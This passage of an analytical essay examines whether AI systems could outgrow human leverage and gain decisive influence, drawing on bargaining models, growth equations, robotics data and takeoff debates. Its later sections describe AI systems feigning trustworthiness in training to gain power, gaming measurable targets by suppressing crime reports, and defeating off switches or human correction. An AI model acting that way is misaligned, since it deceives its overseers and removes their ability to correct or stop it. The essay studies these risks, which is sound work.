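Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if it could make decisions more efficiently. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report,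 and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Many tasks are parts of governing, so the distinction between governing and completing a task is less useful for them than it is for a car. Deciding a single application for housing benefit is a task, but a system that decides all of a city's applications amounts to one that runs its housing policy, particularly if the rules are vague. Whether people still govern depends on whether they set the rules, can find out how the system applies them, and can take the work back. The slogans in the dispute don't settle this, and all the companies involved sell systems that take over more of their customers' work.

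Some people in the AI industry already think rule by AI is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who disliked the prospect but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he urged the audience to reject it and said people agree on it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The belief could be self-fulfilling, since an office that expects AI to make all its decisions in five years has little reason to train new officers, and without them it could not resume making those decisions itself.

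## What AI systems still need from people

An AI system with the widest possible permissions still runs on chips that people made, in a building that people maintain. If all those people stopped working, the system would eventually stop too, so they have *leverage* over it. Leverage is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do to the other. A power company has leverage over a data center because it can cut off the electricity, and an army has leverage because it can destroy the building.

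People with enough leverage could do well even if AI systems did not care about them, because the systems would have to keep them willing to cooperate. How long that might last depends on what people supply and how easily AI systems could replace it.

### What people supply today

| What AI systems need | What people do now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mine and refine materials, run chip factories, adjust the machines | Automation of the whole supply chain, including the machines that make chip-making machines |
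| Power | Run and repair power stations and grids | Robots that can handle breakdowns as well as routine work |
| Construction | Build data centers, factories and power lines | Building machines that need no crews |
| Maintenance | Replace worn parts, often in awkward places | Robots that can repair nearly anything, including one another |
| Legal standing | Sign contracts, own property and go to court | Laws that let AI systems do so, or a system that no court can restrain |
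| Customers | Buy what AI systems produce | Enough trade between AI-run businesses, or direct control of mines, factories and power stations |

Chips may be the hardest of these to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a commercial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a general enough system could recover the rest by trial and error.

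Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died. Cotra explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this population would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them, and repair the power stations and buildings it already had. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains AI systems.

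People would lose much of their leverage long before AI systems stopped needing human workers. If the systems needed only a few thousand workers, they could find willing people or coerce others, and everyone else could not stop the work by refusing to do it. The workers might not need special skills. Cotra and Lee both think AI could eventually direct people through cameras and earpieces, though Lee believes keeping such a society going would take tens of millions of workers.

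### A bargain over resources

In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that people and AI systems will stay in such a relationship because each needs the other. The model has two parties, people and "the AI", which stands for all AI systems together. They divide a stock of resources, with share x going to people and 1 − x to the AI.

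People's payoff, a measure of how well off they are, is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 4. People then reach 0.63 again when 4x is 1, so they need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

If people receive enough to sustain their work and institutions, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ (kappa) is its capability, or output per unit of resources. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ (theta) of that amount. θ measures the AI's independence from people, from 0 if it can produce nothing without them to 1 if it loses nothing.

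Now suppose that the AI doesn't care about people and that conflict with them would cost it nothing. If it keeps all the resources and does without human work, it produces θκ. Giving people a share x is worthwhile only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People need more than 0.25 to be better off than before AI. If sustaining their work takes less than 0.25, a deal can benefit both sides only when θ is below 0.75, meaning the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without people.

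| Output the AI would keep without people | Largest share it would give them | People's payoff at that share, compared with life before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 152% |
| 50% | 50% | 137% |
| 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 52% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Capability cancels out of the condition, so an AI a thousand times as productive would accept the same shares if it still needed people for the same fraction of its output. In this model, greater capability therefore threatens people only if it also makes the AI less dependent on them or changes the bargaining in some other way.

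### Why people might accept less than they had

The table gives the most that the AI would accept, but people might get much less. Their fallback, which is what they would have if bargaining failed, can be worse than life before AI. AI-run businesses could cause this without a war by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

Suppose people would lose half their former payoff in a breakdown, leaving them with about 0.32. A share of 9.5% gives them the same payoff when s is 4. If the AI would keep half its output without people, it could give them up to 50% without being worse off than in a breakdown. But if it had nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it could act faster or wait longer, it could offer barely more than 9.5%. People would accept, since both sides would still do better than in a breakdown, but they would end up about half as well off as before AI.

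Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of values. In 62% of them, some division would have benefited both sides, but only 37% led to agreement on one when the AI did not care about people. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show how much the AI's bargaining power matters.

Competition among AIs to work with people can bid the human share up to 1 − θ. But if several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. A group therefore has leverage when it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite making up 5% of the population controls such an input and stays better off than before AI until the AI could keep 92% of its output without people. The rest of the population becomes worse off much earlier, mainly because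 Mohseni assumes it has less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining breaks down.

People could also rely on their ability to do damage. Suppose an AI would keep 90% of its output without human help, but people could destroy 20% of its maximum output. The 10% it would lose without help and the 20% people could destroy add up to more than the quarter of resources that people need, so the AI would accept a deal that left them better off than before. If the AI then doubled its productivity and people could destroy only the same amount as before, that amount would be just 10% of the new maximum. The total would fall to 20%, which is less than people need. Even the first deal is closer to deterrence than to mutual benefit, because the AI would prefer a world without people.

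### What the model leaves open

Mohseni proves these limits for given values of independence, bargaining power and the costs of conflict. The prediction that people will lose their leverage depends on Mohseni's assumption about how those values change, which is that as capability grows, the AI needs people less, people's threats shrink relative to its output, its bargaining power rises and people have more to lose.

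The assumption that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable is plausible if "capability" includes running mines and chip factories. But AI systems could become much better at mathematics or programming without being able to replace repair crews. Threats from people might not weaken either, because people could use other AI systems to strengthen those threats.

If an AI did become fully independent and immune to threats, it would leave people as well off as before only if it cared about them. Mohseni measures this with a number α (alpha), the weight that the AI gives to people's payoff instead of its own output. When s is 4 and the AI has all the bargaining power, the minimum is

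α = κ/(κ + 1.47).

That gives 0.40 when κ is 1, 0.87 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows. This result also depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that the value of extra resources to it keeps rising relative to their value to people. If s grew as fast as κ, the required weight would stop rising.

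### Reasons to expect lasting security

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested that new tasks for people may keep appearing. If so, AI systems might never become fully independent of people, but only if people kept an advantage in tasks that those systems relied on. Sam Altman expects people's care for one another to give them a lasting advantage over AI, but customers' preference for human teachers, for example, would not make an AI-run mine depend on people.

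The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or answer 10 calls. If the person answers 10 calls, the AI has an extra half hour to write 5 reports. The person's hour is therefore worth up to 5 reports, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

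Smith also notes an exception. If the energy and land that support a person for an hour could instead run another AI for an hour, they would yield 10 reports rather than 5. Trade then gives the AI's owner no reason to support the person. In Mohseni's terms, what people add must be worth more than what they need.

Law might protect people whose work is no longer valuable. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on income from property if everyone accepted a common law. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would benefit from repeated trade with people. Mohseni replies that such trade restrains an AI only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that someone has to enforce the law. If AI systems enforce it, people's protection depends on whether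 those systems care about them.

The legal argument is stronger if many AI systems need the same courts to settle disputes with one another, because taking people's property could make the systems' own property less secure. But the systems might agree on one law for themselves and another for people. Early agreements could help, since people can still refuse to let AI become more independent. But an AI whose power is growing has trouble convincing people that it will keep today's terms, so they might halt a development that could have benefited both sides.

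Lasting partnerships in nature are often very unequal, like the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work, and the number of American horses and mules fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

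Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, points out that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, they can remain as well off as before, even with no leverage. This is a good answer to the claim that independence alone must lead to disaster, but it works better for an AI with modest needs than for an industry that keeps expanding into the land and energy supplies people use.

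### Machines that build more machines

Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research to cause one by speeding up technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast such an economy could grow without any new technology, once AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots for the physical work.

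Binder uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, as well as what equipment and buildings it has. Making more aluminum, for instance, takes a certain amount of ore, electricity and machinery, and making the machinery takes metal. From these tables, one can calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced workers.

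| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Maximum reinvestment, 2017 production methods | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. More factories would be of little use without workers to run them. If workers could be manufactured too, there would be a reason to reinvest much more.

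The start would be slower than the table suggests, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Minerals would be a weaker constraint, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and the economy would then have to switch to other energy sources.

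Physics sets a firmer limit on growth. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, covers the thermodynamic limits. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If power use doubled every year, it would match that in less than 13 years. Growth that fast could not last long on Earth, but people would face competition for land and energy well before it ended.

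The calculation depends heavily on robots being cheap and durable. Binder compares a $30,000 robot with a worker who costs $30 an hour. If the robot works as fast as the person, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous use. But a robot that wore out after 500 hours would cost twice as much as the worker, even before repairs and electricity. Lee considers durability and repair a major obstacle, since a human body can work for decades and heals small injuries.

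### Robots in 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 during the year. These robots mostly do fixed jobs, and people still bring them parts and repair them.

Humanoid robots could in principle take over more of that remaining work, but they are much rarer. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* counts just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13%, or about 2,900 robots, were for manufacturing and 5% were for warehouses and logistics.

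*全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026) puts total worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at more than 38,000 by the end of September, with over 16,000 in the third quarter alone. Shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a much higher count from a Chinese industry body, over 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year. Neither count measures how much useful work the robots do.

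In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production had been doubling every six months up to 2025, but they doubt the trend is reliable because it started from almost nothing and buyers mostly wanted robots for research or marketing. From the third-quarter rate of about 64,000 a year, production would have to double between 10 and 11 times to reach 100 million a year. That would take just over five years if each doubling took six months, or almost 11 years if each took a year.

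The main shortage is of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Because reducers are much easier to make than chips, Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough to create huge demand at the end of 2027.

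That expansion would need people. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. A new factory could open in six to nine months in China but would usually take two years or more elsewhere. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots doing some of this work, which could speed up later stages.

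Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median estimate of 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about what limits robots. Cotra suspects that the main problem is control software, so better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. Lee puts more weight on robots' hands, cost and reliability. Video demonstrations can't settle this, because a robot that folds laundry once may still be too fragile to do it every day.

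Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. Such an economy could still grow quickly. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, output could rise 20-fold before workers ran short. The people doing those tasks could have great leverage because production would stop without them, but they would have to act together to use it, and almost everyone else would be available to replace them.

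## Why the combination could widen the gap steeply, premise by premise

Money, copies, better software and new permissions could each add to an AI system's influence, but each is hard to get. Self-funding agents earn thin margins, copies need machines, research needs experiments, and institutions can refuse access. According to the argument for a steep rise in the influence gap, progress in one of these areas helps to overcome the obstacles in the others. The argument has four premises:

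1. Influence needs several inputs together, such as capability, resources and access.
2. A gain in one input speeds up the growth of the others.
3. These cycles run faster than people and institutions can keep up with, even if AI helps them.
4. No check, such as a law, a rival or an off switch, takes effect in time.

If people could keep up, their influence would grow alongside that of AI systems, and if a check took effect early, the growth would stop while the gap was still small. If influence needs several inputs, that also works against the argument, because a shortage of any one can hold influence back. The couplings therefore have to reach whichever input is scarcest.

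### What joining two cycles does

Suppose a company's AI capability, x, and computing power, y, both start at 1 and grow at a continuously compounded rate of 10% a year. Each then doubles about every 6.9 years (ln 2 / 0.1).

Now suppose that better AI earns money for more processors, and that more processors help to train better AI. If each stock also adds 30% of its own size to the other every year,

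dx/dt = 0.1x + 0.3y and dy/dt = 0.1y + 0.3x.

Since the stocks are equal, both grow by 40% a year and double in ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years. After ten years they are 55 times their starting size, compared with 2.7 times if they had grown separately. The result doesn't depend much on the stocks starting equal, because the larger stock speeds up the smaller one's growth.

The faster growth depends on each stock adding to the other. If the first adds a share a of its own size to the second, and the second adds a share b of its own size to the first, the long-run growth rate is 0.1 + √(ab). When both shares are 0.3, the rate is 40%. If one share falls to 0.03, perhaps because processors are too scarce for money to buy many, the rate drops to about 19%. If that share falls to zero, the rate returns to 10%.

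Growth could be faster still if each stock made the other more productive. A better AI system might get more out of every processor, for example. If both stocks grow at a rate proportional to their product,

dx/dt = dy/dt = 0.4xy,

they again start at 40% a year, but the first doubling takes 1.25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The model reaches infinity after 2.5 years. A minimum generation time would prevent that in reality, though growth could still be very fast.

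At the other extreme, the number of processors might grow by 10% a year however good the software gets, and influence might depend entirely on whichever is in shorter supply, processors or software. Better software would then go unused.

| How the stocks are joined | Influence after 2 years | Influence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| They grow separately | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Each adds 30% of its size to the other | 2.2 | 55 |
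| Growth is proportional to their product | 5 | The model has broken down |
| The scarcer stock sets the pace and gets no help | 1.2 | 2.7 |

To tell which of these four cases applies, we have to know how each input affects the others. Knowing how much capability and compute a company has is not enough, because all four cases start with the same stocks.

### The problem with multiplying everything together

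Influence needs several inputs, and if it were the product of five factors, doubling each would make it 32 times as large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against using such a formula for the risk of catastrophe. A product is zero whenever one factor is zero, but an AI system with no tools can still affect the world through people who act on its advice, and a single action can do lasting harm even if the system stops running straight afterwards.

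Multiplication also requires a meaningful scale for each factor. Rating autonomy and access from 0 to 1 does not make a score of 0.5 on one comparable to 0.5 on the other. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore do not specify the function that relates effective power to capability, autonomy, resources, authority, coordination and the surrounding controls.

The same warning applies to claims that influence will explode. If a system already has more compute than it can use, doubling its compute doesn't increase its influence, even if a product formula predicts that it will. The substitution formula for intelligence and access avoids part of this problem because it leaves open how well one input can replace another.

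Inputs can still reinforce one another strongly. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with an S-shaped formula,

score = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

where u rises with each factor and can rise further when factors occur together. Suppose, with invented values, that u starts at −4 and that each of three factors adds 1. The score goes from 0.02 with no factors to 0.27 with all three. If each pair of factors adds another 1, the score is 0.05 with one factor, 0.27 with two and 0.88 with three. The third factor then matters about 20 times as much as the first.

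Nobody has measured these values for AI, so the formula shows only that a steep rise is possible without a sudden jump in any single input. The formula supports a weaker version of the first premise, in which inputs often strengthen one another but some routes to influence need only one or two of them.

### Bottlenecks and ceilings

The main objection to the second premise is that some scarce input will break the cycle. Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to examine this objection by adding money to their model of AI research. In the extended model, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more compute and data. The model can describe a whole economy or a single company, and the effect is already visible in companies.

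They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better AI raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute and data make AI 0.5% better, that loop has a strength of 0.25. Progress accelerates without outside help if three strengths add up to more than 1:

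- **Software.** Better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better.
- **Training.** Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more training compute and data.
- **Research.** Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

With invented strengths of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20, the loops total 1.05, which is enough to sustain the acceleration, although no loop could do so alone. If customers are slow to adopt better AI and revenue responds half as strongly, the training and research loops lose half their strength. The total then falls to about 0.83, which is too low to sustain the acceleration. So which products hospitals and banks decide to buy could affect whether AI research accelerates.

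The loops also run at different speeds. A better algorithm can help researchers within days, while revenue helps only after a company has used it to build a data center. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They also list five further elasticities that someone would need to estimate before applying the full condition.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply to the bottleneck objection. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth reach a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

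That condition is demanding because AI must keep removing shortages as they appear, including shortages of chips, electricity and skilled repair crews. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, but people still direct that work today. The simulation shows how two modest-looking loops could combine, but it is weak evidence that they will.

Saturation is a different problem, because an input can stop improving even if nothing is scarce. For example, if a program already uses a processor at 50% of its possible efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. Ord uses the standard equation for growth with a ceiling, K:

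dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

The second term is tiny at first and cancels the growth as A approaches K. If k is 0.4 and A starts at 1, a tenfold rise takes 5.8 years without a ceiling, 6.0 years with a ceiling of 100, and 10 years with a ceiling of 12. Saturation is therefore a good objection only for inputs that are already fairly close to their limits. Some algorithms are close to theirs, but AI software as a whole has improved by large factors without obviously nearing a limit.

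Even rapid progress inside a company might have little effect outside it for some time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers who expect gradual change think AI's capability and its economic effects will rise together, while those who expect a sudden takeoff think capability could rise before the economic effects do. In a sudden takeoff, most of the acceleration might happen before the public had seen the resulting products. This would leave other people less time to respond, but it would also deprive the company of revenue from customers, which would weaken two of the three loops.

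### When people use the same AI

People can use AI too, which may help them keep up. Suppose people and AI systems each start with 1 unit of influence, growth compounds continuously, and AI systems' influence grows at 40% a year. If people's influence grows at 10% a year, AI systems have 20 times as much as people after ten years. If AI helps people's influence grow at 35% a year, AI systems have only about 1.6 times as much as people, and people have 33 times as much as they started with. Even then, the difference between the two grows from zero to more than 21 units.

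The case for a steep rise therefore needs AI to help its own growth considerably more than it helps people. Ord thinks it may, because recursive self-improvement would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research, discussion within companies or society's understanding of what was happening. It would also make the jumps between models larger, leaving fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The uneven speedup is plausible because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, which doesn't include deciding wisely how a country should handle AI.

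But institutions do not have to match the speed of AI development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and a regulator takes six months to review one. If the company can release models immediately, it will have released three more by the time the first review ends. If it has to wait for approval, the review time limits how quickly it can release them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that a slow response does not show that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior.

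A harder problem is whether people can judge the help they get from AI. In the essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the game theorist Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to fairly simple systems on familiar questions, people may find it much harder to disagree with a superhuman system about whether an even more capable one is safe. A regulator that approves whatever its AI recommends would work faster but add little to human influence.

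### Rivals, laws and off switches

Rival AI systems could keep any one system from getting too far ahead, provided they are independent of each other. A bank's AI can look for fraud by other AI systems, and a government can use one company's model to inspect another's. Rivalry does less to prevent AI systems as a group from gaining influence over people, because people benefit from it only if some of the rivals work for them.

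Law can also slow or stop the process. Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, such as monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels. Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators that manage serious hazards. This is good evidence that institutions adapt, but many of those standards followed accidents. A cycle that runs in months would leave less time to learn from accidents.

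Turning off a system is the most direct check, and in many settings it works. Sienicki and Sienicki say it depends on three conditions: people notice the danger in time, they can find and reach the machines involved, and stopping those machines does not cause something worse. All three are easy to meet for a model in one company's data center, but harder if the activity has spread through several organizations or if a hospital cannot treat patients without the system. Switching off the source also does not undo instructions that other people or programs have already carried out.

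The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people delegate work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could prevent them from stopping it. Nearly all of those doing anything in the world would be AI workers who opposed stopping it.

The checks together may be weaker than they look, because they may not fail independently. If each of four checks had a 70% chance of working and they did fail independently, the chance that all four failed would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. But if all of them rely on someone noticing the problem, and there is a 20% chance that nobody does, the chance that all four fail is at least 20%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which seem separate may depend on the same information, infrastructure or institutions.

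The fourth premise is therefore most doubtful early on, when AI systems still run on known machines and people have leverage over them. It becomes more plausible if people don't use that leverage during this period.

### One system far ahead

Even if all four premises are true, they do not determine who would gain the influence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea that it could be a single system or project. Such a project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough strategic superiority to achieve complete world domination. This may be much harder to achieve than the ability to cause destruction, because a dominant power might also need to be safe from existing and future attacks.

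Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Two coupled stocks growing at a continuous rate of 40% a year take about 17 years to increase a thousandfold. Coupling can therefore make growth much steeper without producing anything like Bostrom's fast takeoff.

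Whether a small lead becomes decisive also depends on the kind of growth. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both grow by 40% a year, the leader always has about 11% more than its rival. If each company's growth is instead proportional to the product of its own stocks, the leader starts with the same 11% lead but has twice as much as its rival after two years and six times as much about ten weeks later. Fast growth therefore produces a single winner only if the growth rate itself rises and the rival cannot copy the leader.

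*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive after a rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the military advantage to overcome even nuclear deterrents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that this view may rest on the wrong comparison. A very advanced AI might defeat an opponent with today's systems, but the leader's closest competitor would have systems only slightly behind the leader's. The reply is strong unless each system speeds up development of the next so much that the leader keeps pulling away, which the article accepts is possible.

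The project that gets ahead may also fail to control the AI system it has built, in which case the system would win the race instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one country could win such a race, and that humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

### Growth across an economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the single-winner picture in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff).

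Hanson started with tools that help improve other tools. Sometimes a group of them improve one another quickly in a short, strong cycle, but such bursts usually end soon. By Hanson's count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He then imagined a company called UberTool that kept its improved tools secret and used them to make better ones, until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

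Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this for years and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team never came close to taking over an industry, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ideas.

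Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows when competitors keep secrets and when early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards. It also shrinks when competitors need inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also go to the competitors that supply it. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less dominance than earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

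Yudkowsky agreed with all of Hanson's factors and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that many people can share a good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

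Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence now than it was in 2008. His tools helped people write and communicate, but people still had to think of each improvement. AI systems now propose and test improvements themselves, and a large population of them might supply many of the small insights that Hanson thought required a community. But information about AI still leaks quickly, and widely available models follow the best ones within months. By Hanson's criteria, this favors several competitors over one.

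Hanson's scenario is gradual only in some respects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors built on one another's work over decades. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every 15 years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year. One company would not necessarily dominate the others, but people who owned nothing and could not do useful work could have very little influence.

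### Slow loss of control

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which people lose control without any one system taking over. AI helps people pursue goals they can easily measure, such as reducing reported crime, much more than goals they can't, such as preventing crimes that nobody reports. A police force that rewards AI for reducing reported crime may therefore get a system that suppresses complaints.

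People notice such failures at first and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to fix without more AI, which they also have to judge by something measurable. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really are getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

An AI system that tries to expand its own influence has good reason to perform well in training, because developers keep whatever performs well. Tests may therefore fail to distinguish it from a system that does what people want. If people give more power to systems that seem trustworthy, its best way to gain power is to seem trustworthy. Automated inspectors could help, but developers would have trained them in the same way, so the same doubt would apply to them.

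These systems behave well as long as people could recover from a revolt. A war or a serious cyberattack might make recovery impossible, and many systems might then stop cooperating at about the same time. There may also be no visible disaster, and a military leader might simply give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

Christiano does not know how often training produces systems that seek influence. Developers improve models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to deceive anyone. The first part of the story is more robust than the second because it does not require such systems.

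The differences from Bostrom's picture can also be smaller than they look. The AI researcher Carl Shulman replied to Christiano that the story misleads readers into thinking it involves no robot armies, although AI systems that could overpower humanity would by then control most military force. Wei Dai suggested that AI-run companies could merge more easily than human ones. Some countries might let one AI run their whole economy to gain an edge, and that AI could eventually gain a decisive advantage, so a slow loss of control might still end with a single winner.

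| | One system far ahead | Growth across an economy | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains influence | One project, or the system it built | Many firms and AI systems, and those who own them | Many systems that officially work for people |
| Growth it requires | Accelerating and hard to copy | Fast or slow, with improvements that spread | Fast or slow |
| Evidence against it | Rivals stay close behind | One project pulls away from all the others | People can still correct the systems or do without them |

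### Would rivals start even if both preferred to wait?

Somebody has to start the cycles, and companies or governments that fear the result could agree not to. Conitzer examines this with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process started does an expected damage of r to both players.

If both start and the damage adds up, each player gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r regardless of what the other does, so each player will start whenever r is below 1. When r is between ½ and 1, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both start even though both would be better off if neither did.

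The result changes if a second process adds no further risk. This could be the case if either all such processes destroy humanity or none do, and nobody knows which. Once one player has started a process, the other might as well start one too and take the benefit.

| Expected damage, r | Does the damage add up? | Each player's payoff if both start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Yes | ½ | Start, and both gain |
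| ¾ | Yes | −½ | Start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | Wait |
| 3/2 | No | −½ | Do whatever the other player does |

Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbors who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one neighbor lights candles, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other loses nothing by lighting some too. Both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer thinks they might end up in the bad outcome because they have always lit small candles and carry on from habit when only large ones are for sale.

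In that case, the outcome depends on how much each player trusts the other to wait. A player who thinks the other will wait with probability q does better by waiting if q is above 1/r. That means being more than two-thirds sure when r is 3/2, but only more than 10% sure when r is 10. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could therefore make a large difference, especially if the players agree that the danger is great.

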